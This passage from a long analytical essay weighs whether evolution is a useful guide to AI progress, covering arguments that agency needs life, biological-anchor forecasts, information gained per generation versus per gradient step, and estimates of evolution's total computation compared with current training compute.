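Experiments can count against applying this theorem to human behaviour, although they cannot refute a valid theorem. Pretraining a language model is close to Ingenia's task, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. Language models pick plausible next words far more often than random draws from a dictionary would, and they usually do better with more preceding text. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text from the internet is a narrow and distorted sample of what people do.

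A better test would use new situations of increasing complexity and record what people do in them. If a model kept predicting their behaviour clearly better than chance while the resources needed for training rose only moderately, that would be strong evidence against the claim of intractability. The two sides would have to agree on the test beforehand. Otherwise, a sceptic could dismiss any success by citing Van Rooij and colleagues, who say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

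### Whether an agent has to be alive

The remaining argument concerns what developers select rather than how long they spend selecting. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman start from the fact that a living cell continually makes and repairs the parts that keep it going. If this process stops, the cell falls apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, and in this sense it has goals of its own. A chess program wins or loses only by a standard that people gave it, and losing every game would not harm it.

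Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman next turn to affordances, the opportunities that an agent's surroundings offer for reaching its goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut, and no list of its uses could be complete. From this they infer that no algorithm can deal with affordances in general. They hold that only organisms can exploit truly new ones, and conclude that AI research in its present, algorithmic form cannot achieve general intelligence.

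Jaeger develops the contrast between organisms and algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argues that organisms make themselves, set their own goals, and have no clear division between software and hardware. They also live in a world where most problems are poorly defined, while algorithms work on problems that somebody has already defined. He considers true agency in algorithmic systems extremely unlikely.

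If this is right, engineers can skip less of evolution than Shulman and Bostrom thought. They thought engineers could ignore much of what evolved before nervous systems, but according to the argument from life, what agency depends on evolved during that period.

Some animal experiments support the idea that problem-solving is older than brains. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles that experimenters gave an eye on the tail. The eye's nerve connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain, but the tadpoles could learn from what they saw. Flatworms placed in a barium solution lost their heads, then changed the activity of only a handful of genes and grew new heads that worked despite the barium. Neither animal needed new rounds of mutation and selection to cope with a situation its ancestors had probably never met.

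But Pezzulo and Levin treat life as a source of designs for machines. They want engineers to copy principles such as building systems from active parts that can rebuild their abilities. They use a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, which is reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and they count even holding a quantity near a set level as a small goal. By that definition, a machine can have goals without being alive.

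Functionalists go further and define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, interacts with other states and affects behaviour, not by what it is made of. On this view, a robot that monitors its battery and damage, and changes its plans to keep working, would have goals in the sense that matters for agency. Jaeger can reply that people chose those goals for the robot, but animals did not choose to feel hunger either, since hunger evolved by natural selection.

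The step from affordances to algorithms is also doubtful. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, but people work out a use when they need one, from what they know about the object and the task. The argument needs a reason why a program could not do the same, and the endlessness of the list is not such a reason. Self-maintenance may also be possible inside computers. Zare proposes software units that maintain themselves and compete for a limited supply of computational energy, though only as a theoretical framework. Jaeger would presumably object that such units still do not make the machine they run on.

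In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness and argues that it depends on our nature as living organisms. In his account, the most basic experience of being a self comes from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help keep the body alive. He thinks consciousness is unlikely in AI on its current path, but more plausible in systems that become more like brains or living things.

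Functionalists often answer with a thought experiment, made well known by Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems strange to suppose that experience fades, or that it vanishes at some particular neuron. A biological naturalist can reply that neurons have a metabolism as well as passing signals, and that a device that reproduced everything relevant about them might have to be alive.

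This dispute matters much less for usable self-models, because none of the four grades requires a system to feel anything. Machines could acquire all four even if Seth is entirely right about consciousness. He would deny that having them makes a machine conscious.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman make a claim about abilities, so observations can count against it more directly. One could place a program among unfamiliar objects, take away the obvious tool for a task, and see whether it finds uses for the objects that nobody listed or trained it to find. Repeated success across very different tasks would be hard to reconcile with their view. They could still say that the program's goals were borrowed, but they would then need to name something an agent with borrowed goals cannot do.

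Evidence against Seth's view would be harder to get, because a language model's descriptions of feelings are such weak evidence that it has them. Partial versions of the replacement experiment might help. If patients had large parts of the brain replaced by devices without a metabolism, and both their reports and the best available physiological signs of consciousness stayed normal, biological naturalism would look much less plausible. If experience faded as the living tissue was replaced, functionalists would have to explain why.

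## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison

Moravec expected intelligent machines soon and Yampolskiy doubts that selection will produce them, but both reason by comparison with evolution. A third group thinks the comparison is a poor basis for either view. If gradient descent on human text is different enough from evolution, the billions of years that evolution took are no reason to expect AI development to be slow, and evolution's success without foresight is little reason to expect it to be fast.

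### Forecasts that start from biology

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long objected to forecasts that start from biology. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of mostly imaginary conversations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he reviews several. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and expected human-level AI around then. He was nearly right about the computers. Another forecaster, whom Yudkowsky doesn't name, added up the operations of all the brains that existed before modern humans, got about 10⁴³, and concluded that AI was a long way off.

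Yudkowsky thinks both made the same mistake. In his view, when a mind can be built depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building one, and how much computing power it requires at that level of knowledge. Only the available computing power is easy to graph. Biology gives a rough estimate of the computing power needed by a process with no knowledge, but researchers know more every year.

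Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy very differently, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on huge numbers of neurons working at the same time. A chip can do a billion steps one after another in that second, so it can do some jobs with far less computation than a brain needs.

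The comparison goes too far if it means that computation matters as little as wattage, because learning and thinking consist of computation, not heat. But the amount of computation needed does depend on the method, so a figure for one method is a bad best guess for another, though it may still be useful as an upper bound. Yudkowsky himself calls the 10⁴³ figure a predictable overestimate, since repeating evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do, and knowledge rarely goes backwards. Forecasters call such an estimate the evolution anchor, and they also use it as an upper bound.

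Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimated how many parameters a network would need to match a brain and what training it would cost. According to *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a different and cheaper route. The report also assumed that better methods halve the computation needed every two or three years. He replied that, if so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power AlphaGo used, which he found absurd.

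*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the Bio Anchors report's forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, which favours Yudkowsky. But it also credits the report with predicting the AI boom and with being right on most points where others challenged it. Computation has been a much better guide to progress than wattage would have been, even though the biological estimate led to a date that now looks too late.

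### What evolution changes and what training changes

A gene affects how an animal thinks only indirectly. The genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain learns for months or years, and the animal leaves some number of offspring. Only that number influences which genes become more common. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a neural network's parameters directly.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes proposes a different analogy between biology and AI. He compares the genome to the code that sets up and trains a network, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained network. The engineers who write the code play the role of evolution.

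The human genome is too small to contain a separate instruction for each connection in the brain. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the genome's maximum capacity at 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four types, which takes two bits to record. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons influence each other. That is about 17,000 synapses for every bit in the genome.

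Byrnes infers that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. He later added a correction that the number of synapses is not the amount of information they store. A hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks the conclusion holds on very conservative assumptions. Unlike evolution, gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly. A network with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times as much as the genome could hold.

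Nearly everything that animals learned over the course of evolution was also lost. Quintin Pope roughly estimates this loss in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which is about whether AI abilities will jump as suddenly as human ones did. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. In most species, those updates are lost when the animal dies, and its young start again. The rate is a guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the brain would still make about 1.2 million updates for each one made by evolution.

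AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Pope cites GPT-4, for which OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. To copy evolution, a developer would instead have to run a billion steps of training, delete the network, make one small change to the set-up and start again. Pope concludes that once we know why evolution was slow, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, evolution is of no further use in forecasting.

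Engineers could still let an automatic search invent the learning algorithm, as Clune hopes to do. Byrnes expects this to be too slow. If each candidate must learn about the world from scratch, he thinks a single trial will take at least weeks or months. If engineers compare two candidates a month and keep the better one, they gain at most 12 bits of information a year, which is enough to tune a few settings but not to invent a new algorithm. Testing a thousand candidates at once and keeping the best would raise the gain only to about 10 bits a month. By comparison, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, learned from many gigabytes of experience.

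Byrnes adds that an algorithm discovered inside a neural network would probably run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it might have to multiply large tables of numbers, because that is mostly what such networks do. A chip can sort a list directly in far less time, but only if a programmer knows that the algorithm needs to sort one.

Byrnes's argument is weaker where trials are short. Many of the experiments Clune describes use small tasks, and an algorithm that learns small tasks well may also work on large ones. Byrnes also relies on the fact that people had designed every well-known learning algorithm up to that time, but this doesn't prove that people must design future ones. He concedes that GPT-3, an early large language model, can work some things out from the material in its prompt. Gradient descent produced that ability during pretraining without anyone programming it, although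 Byrnes doubts that this limited kind of learning could be enough for general intelligence.

### Information gained in each generation

One bit is the information needed to rule out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking the best of N variants therefore supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two variants and 10 bits for 1,024. Keeping the better half of a population also supplies 1 bit by this count. In an earlier post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky describes two parents who have 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. This halves the number of children three times, so selection supplies 3 bits.

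He thought 1 bit per generation was realistic for mammals, and he emphasised that the whole gene pool has to share it. Suppose one mutation gives its carriers 50 per cent more offspring and another gives them 1 per cent more. Many animals with only the first mutation will outbreed animals with only the second, so selection for the first interferes with selection for the second.

Roughly one generation a year since the earliest known nervous systems gives 500 million generations. At 1 bit per generation, they supply at most 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes, which would fill less than a tenth of the human genome.

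This limit is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In the same post, Yudkowsky calculated that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA against copying errors. He withdrew that figure after his simulation failed to match it, though he still thought that about 1 bit per generation agreed with the pace of evolution. In a forum comment, Phil Goetz objects to how the bits are counted. There are about 2⁹⁶ ways to choose 50 animals out of 100, so learning exactly which 50 are fitter supplies about 96 bits rather than 1. But much of that information is about particular animals and may be lost when sexual reproduction reshuffles their genes.

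In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed an early limit on how much information a population can gain per generation. As Hledík and colleagues explain, he and others concluded that the gain can't exceed the population's "cost of selection", a measure of how unequally its members reproduce. In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay argued that sex greatly raises the limit. With mutation alone, a population gains roughly 1 bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

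Sex helps because two useful mutations that arise in different animals can combine in one descendant, whereas without sex their lineages compete until one disappears. MacKay's result assumes each gene adds a separate amount to fitness. Real genes often depend on each other, so his figure is probably too generous. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised his model to help explain when evolutionary search that mixes parents is more powerful than simple trial-and-error improvement.

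Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population. The number k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the average cost of selection, which for a given population is

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of the population that has a particular genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If the better half of a population leaves all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Kimura's rule would then allow 1 bit per generation. With 10,000 sexually reproducing individuals, the new limit is 20,000 bits. Population size comes in because selection influences who becomes a parent separately for each new individual.

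A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that a new variant takes over in a single generation, the gain falls to 1 bit per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had two versions, one of which raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection hardly affected any single gene, maintaining about 0.09 bits in each, but it maintained 88 bits across the whole genome at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

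In theory, then, evolution can be surprisingly fast. A population of 10,000 with a selection cost of 0.03 bits per generation could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. Under the older rule, it would gain 30,000 bits, less than 4 kilobytes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik think evolution was unlikely to have been this fast, because some selection was probably strong, and therefore inefficient, and because changes in what selection favoured could undo earlier gains.

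So 60 megabytes is not a firm ceiling on what evolution could have accumulated. The genome's capacity of 750 megabytes is a firmer one, at least for what an animal inherits in its DNA, and it is still far below the size of a large network. The higher rate also helps engineers less than it might seem to, because they have to spend resources on each variant they test. Twenty thousand bits from 10,000 individuals is 2 bits per individual, and in nature each one had to live a whole life to provide them.

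### What a gradient supplies

Suppose a language model with a billion parameters reads "The cat sat on the" and has to predict the next word. Working out how to adjust all of its parameters takes only a few times as much computation as making the prediction. Finding the same adjustments by changing one parameter at a time would take about a billion additional runs of the network.

The example supplies far fewer than a billion bits. The computer derives the whole list from the current network and one short piece of text, so the list cannot contain more new information than the text does. If the model gave the right word probability p, learning the word supplies log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

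At 3 bits per word, ten trillion words of training text provide 30 trillion bits, or almost 4 terabytes. This is 60,000 times what 500 million generations of evolution provide at 1 bit each. The network doesn't retain all of it, and much of it is about spelling, names and turns of phrase, so the ratio doesn't mean that pretraining produces intelligence 60,000 times faster. But it does show why the number of generations evolution needed is a poor guide to the number of training steps a network needs.

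Training's information advantage over natural selection is much smaller in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. If a system works through a long task and learns only whether it succeeded, the attempt supplies at most 1 bit of information, even if it took thousands of steps. In this respect, reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than it resembles pretraining. Gradient descent can still use that bit to adjust all the parameters at once, and the system keeps what it has learned for the next attempt. But developers often train agents this way to pursue goals over many steps, so the information argument is weakest for some of the abilities that make an agent sophisticated.

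### Learning from people

Pretraining also differs from evolution in where its information comes from. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, made this point in an October 2025 interview quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. He is reluctant to take inspiration from animal brains because "we're not doing training by evolution". Developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet, so he says they are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, quoted in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls the models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

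The people who wrote those documents had brains shaped by evolution, a lifetime of experience, and knowledge passed down from earlier generations. Pope estimates that even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Language models can learn directly from the written part of that accumulated knowledge.

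Pretraining makes any later selection much easier. An untrained network asked to book a train journey produces random characters. Like the bacteria taking IQ tests in Clune's example, it is unlikely to succeed however many times it tries. A pretrained model has been trained on text about timetables, tickets and missed connections, so it may succeed one time in ten, and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever it did when it succeeded.

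If this is right, developers who train a language model in a short time have not necessarily outpaced evolution, because they have reused some of its results. Their speed is also little evidence of how long they would need to produce a comparable agent without human data. But evolution's billions of years are no obstacle to developers who can start from its results.

### How much structure evolution supplied

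The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn fast because evolution supplied the structure of their brains. If Zador is right, Byrnes's comparison of an AI training run with an animal's lifetime of learning is misleading, because the animal starts with the results of a very long search while a network usually starts with random parameters. Training would have to accomplish what both evolution and childhood learning do for an animal, which would make evolution's timescale relevant again.

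Karpathy agrees with much of this. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he pointed out that zebras can walk as soon as they are born. They cannot have learned this by trial and error, so evolution must have some way of encoding the connections of a working brain in DNA. He has also called pretraining a "crappy" kind of evolution, meaning a poor but practical way to give a system a useful starting point. That makes evolution a better comparison than his contrast between ghosts and animals suggests. Pretraining might be more fairly compared to evolution and childhood together.

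The gap between the size of the genome and the number of synapses does not refute Zador, because a genome can use rules instead of listing every connection. A single rule that connects all neurons of one type to nearby neurons of another type could create millions of synapses. Byrnes accepts that people are born with instincts and a tendency to look for certain patterns, but he denies that they are born with knowledge, by which he means a web of connected concepts that they can use for prediction and planning.

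Dwarkesh Patel made a similar distinction when he interviewed Karpathy and questioned his comparison of evolution with pretraining. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports Patel's argument that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself, while pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy replied that DNA does contain learning algorithms, in a miraculously compressed form, but that he aims to build useful things, not animals.

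Patel's distinction answers only part of Zador's objection, because a good learning algorithm could be short and still very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet no computer could find it by guessing. Evolution had an easier task, since partial successes could survive and spread. Still, the genome's small size shows how little information evolution stored, not how many variants failed first. Byrnes has to reply that engineers can discover the main principles of learning by thinking and experimenting, without repeating evolution's search.

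If Byrnes is right, a learning algorithm written by people in a modest amount of code should eventually learn new skills from about as little experience as an animal needs. If Zador is right, such algorithms will keep needing far more experience unless engineers copy structure from real brains or run a long search of their own. Pretrained models are not a clean test of this disagreement, because a model that picks up a new task from three examples may have read about thousands of similar tasks.

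### Whether copying evolved minds counts

Even if a language model can plan, cope with unfamiliar problems and predict its own mistakes, one might object that this does not show that selection in artificial systems can create such abilities. Natural selection created them in people, people left traces of them in writing, and pretraining copied the traces. On this view, the time pretraining takes is not evidence of how long it takes to create the abilities, just as the time a camera takes to photograph a painting is not evidence of how long it takes to learn to paint.

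The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when sophisticated agents will exist doesn't need to know where their abilities came from. An agent that learned to plan well from human plans has the same effects on the world as one whose ancestors evolved in a simulation. But someone who wants to know what artificial selection can do can count only the abilities that were not already in the data.

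Researchers can sometimes tell whether selection added an ability or the model already had it from pretraining. They can test the model on problems whose solutions appear nowhere in its data, once after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning. Selection has probably added an ability if the model now solves a problem it had never solved before, even in thousands of attempts. If it only succeeds more often, selection may just have made an existing ability more reliable. AlphaGo's surprising strategies suggest that systems can go beyond what people have shown them, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

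A system that learned without any human data would avoid the problem altogether. The computer scientist Richard Sutton criticises language models for depending on human data, and TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy accepts much of the criticism. But Karpathy doubts that animals learn from nothing, because evolution has already set so much of their brains at birth. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build a system that learns only by interacting with the world, without imitating people.

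## How much computation evolution used, and how much is available now

One way to find out whether a system can become a sophisticated agent without imitating people would be to repeat evolution's search on computers. How long this would take depends on how much computation the search needs, and published estimates range from about 10³⁷ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The range is wide partly because some people count only the activity of nervous systems, while others start from the energy in sunlight or the computation needed to simulate atoms.

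### Adding up the activity of nervous systems

The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra multiplies how long nervous systems have existed by how much computation they did per second.

She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the rate, she uses nematodes, small worms that number about 10²¹. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. The sum is then:

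10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, compute nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the human population was far smaller for most of our history, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as roughly a nematode. She says she did not investigate these figures thoroughly. Her estimate of the number of nematodes ranges from 10²⁰ to 10²², and this uncertainty alone could change the total by a factor of ten in either direction.

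Cotra also saw reasons to raise or lower the estimate. It leaves out the precursors of neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. But engineers could reduce the computation needed by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She left the figure at 10⁴¹, partly to allow for these opposing considerations.

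Shulman and Bostrom instead multiply 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to account for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They then estimate how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year. Their answer is a speed, in FLOP per second. Multiplying it by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's.

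| How the computer models neurons | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, in outline | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons made of many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

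Shulman and Bostrom estimate that matching evolution's computation would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the simplest models twice gives 10³¹. The error doesn't affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and computing speed was increasing tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ would take 100 years, and reaching 10³⁴ would take 120.

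With the low end corrected, the two estimates agree closely. Cotra's worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the same rate as Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each. The totals still differ by a factor of three because Shulman and Bostrom count a billion years. Mistaking the printed speed of 10³¹ for a total would make the estimates appear to differ by ten orders of magnitude.

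The agreement depends on the assumption that a neuron needs so few operations. If the simulation has to reproduce the electrical behaviour of real neurons, the total rises to about 4 × 10⁴⁷. Researchers don't know how much detail matters even for the human brain, and estimates of the computation needed to simulate it range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

### Simulating the world as well

Neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and touches, so a computer that simulates them must also simulate a world around them. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that Cotra left out the computation this world would need. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed a world would have to be to produce intelligent life. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP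 per second, while a supercomputer built only to simulate the atmosphere performs 6 × 10¹⁶.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation such simulations would add. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running an older atmospheric simulator takes about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total. But this comparison understates the computation needed, because one copy of Minecraft could not serve as the environment for 10²¹ worms.

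A better reply to Sempere is that a fraction of Cotra's total would be enough to simulate a detailed planet. Suppose the environment gets half as much computation as the nervous systems, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which would raise Cotra's total by only half. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre square would get 10¹² FLOP per second, enough to run two copies of Minecraft.

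However, each of those squares contains 200 million worms on average, leaving 5,000 FLOP per second for the surroundings of each worm. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's. That seems far too much, since a nervous system that performs 10,000 FLOP per second couldn't use such a detailed world. An environment that takes about as much computation as the neurons seems a more reasonable guess, though nobody has tested it. Sempere thinks most readers should change their forecasts by between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

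*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further and gives neurons no special treatment. It counts atoms, because natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so the workings of the heart matter as much as those of the brain. The essay takes 10²⁸ atoms for each of 10¹⁰ people and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The essay prints 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider a typo.) They add that one operation per atom is probably far too few and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

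The essay is right about what selection acts on. But a programmer can use a single number for an animal's energy to find out whether it starves, without simulating its heart atom by atom. So 10⁶⁰ is the computation needed to copy nature, and running selection takes much less. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, to be more efficient than the one most like nature.

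Leaving out details is risky, though, because somebody has to know which ones are dispensable. Jennifer Lin raises a similar problem about which designs to search. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Evolution had such a set in the forms that DNA can produce. An engineer who searched the wrong set could use 10⁴¹ FLOP without finding a general intelligence.

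### Estimates from energy and chemistry

Ahuja and Schmidt describe how the forecaster Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from energy instead of counting animals. The estimate uses Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature. The Earth has about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of solar energy available each year. At three degrees above absolute zero, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.

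Erdil then lowers the figure in four steps:

- Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the limit.
- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than three degrees above absolute zero.

Together these steps remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's final estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt list this figure with the simulations of the whole Earth, but it estimates how much computation nature could have done with its energy. Simulating nature could take more computation than that because, as they point out, a computer may use more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

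Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of people instead of the theoretical limit. This gives an upper bound because people presumably turn energy into computation more efficiently than bare rock in sunlight does. The bound is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the brain's energy consumption, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ based on the whole body's. Their best guesses are much lower, about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

These upper bounds appear to confirm Cotra's figure, but they are very sensitive to the inputs. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of Erdil's full energy budget would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's bound. Their lower figures must depend on other assumptions about the energy available or how brains use it. They warn that measuring evolution in FLOP is "weird" and may not indicate what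 a future AI system needs.

*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) gives a more recent and even larger estimate, but in "bio-ops" rather than FLOP. A bio-op is a small molecular change that does something for an organism, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight. Dividing this by the energy of typical bonds gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops per second, or about 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over the four billion years of life.

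Counting the brain's activity in bio-ops gives a much larger number than counting it in FLOP. Lloyd and Reilly's figures imply that about 10¹⁵ signals cross its synapses per second, close to Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP. But each signal releases about 10,000 molecules, so they count 10¹⁹ bio-ops for the same activity. That is at most a few per cent of the human body's bio-ops, and plants and bacteria have no neurons. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰ bio-ops therefore went into growing and staying alive.

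Lloyd and Reilly contrast their total with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of text that developers have used to train language models, and conclude that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as the nervous system. But the gap between the numbers has no clear meaning, because bits of text are data and bio-ops are events. The computation used in training would be a fairer comparison, though still a poor one, because bio-ops include events, such as a cell digesting sugar, that don't test designs for a brain.

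### The computation available today

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's language model Grok 4. Newer models may have used more, since developers often keep the figure secret. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. By her figures, the nervous systems alive in our ancestors' time did as much computation every 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training run.

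Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation. Present systems therefore use much more computation in training than a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, but far less than evolution did.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train the largest language models grows fivefold each year, which means that it doubles about every five months. At that rate, Cotra's total is about 20 years beyond Grok 4. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for the growth rate, which would put it between 18 and 24 years away. The other estimates give these waiting times:

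| What the estimate counts | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the human body's efficiency (best guess) | 2 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 15 |
| Worm-like nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| Neurons, in the simplest model | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 21 |
| Sunlight, from the Landauer limit | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| Neurons, in the most detailed model | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 36 |
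| Atoms | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 48 |

The estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude but the waiting times by only 33 years, which is a reason to be suspicious of the projections. If computation grows fivefold each year, even an enormous requirement appears to be only decades away, so the waiting times depend almost entirely on whether that growth can last.

The current growth in training computation almost certainly can't last for 20 years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so the largest training runs have been taking a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how many chips the world makes. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. If training computation also grew by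 a factor of only 2.5 a year, it would take about 36 years to reach 10⁴¹.

Companies have also lengthened their training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't use more chips at once.

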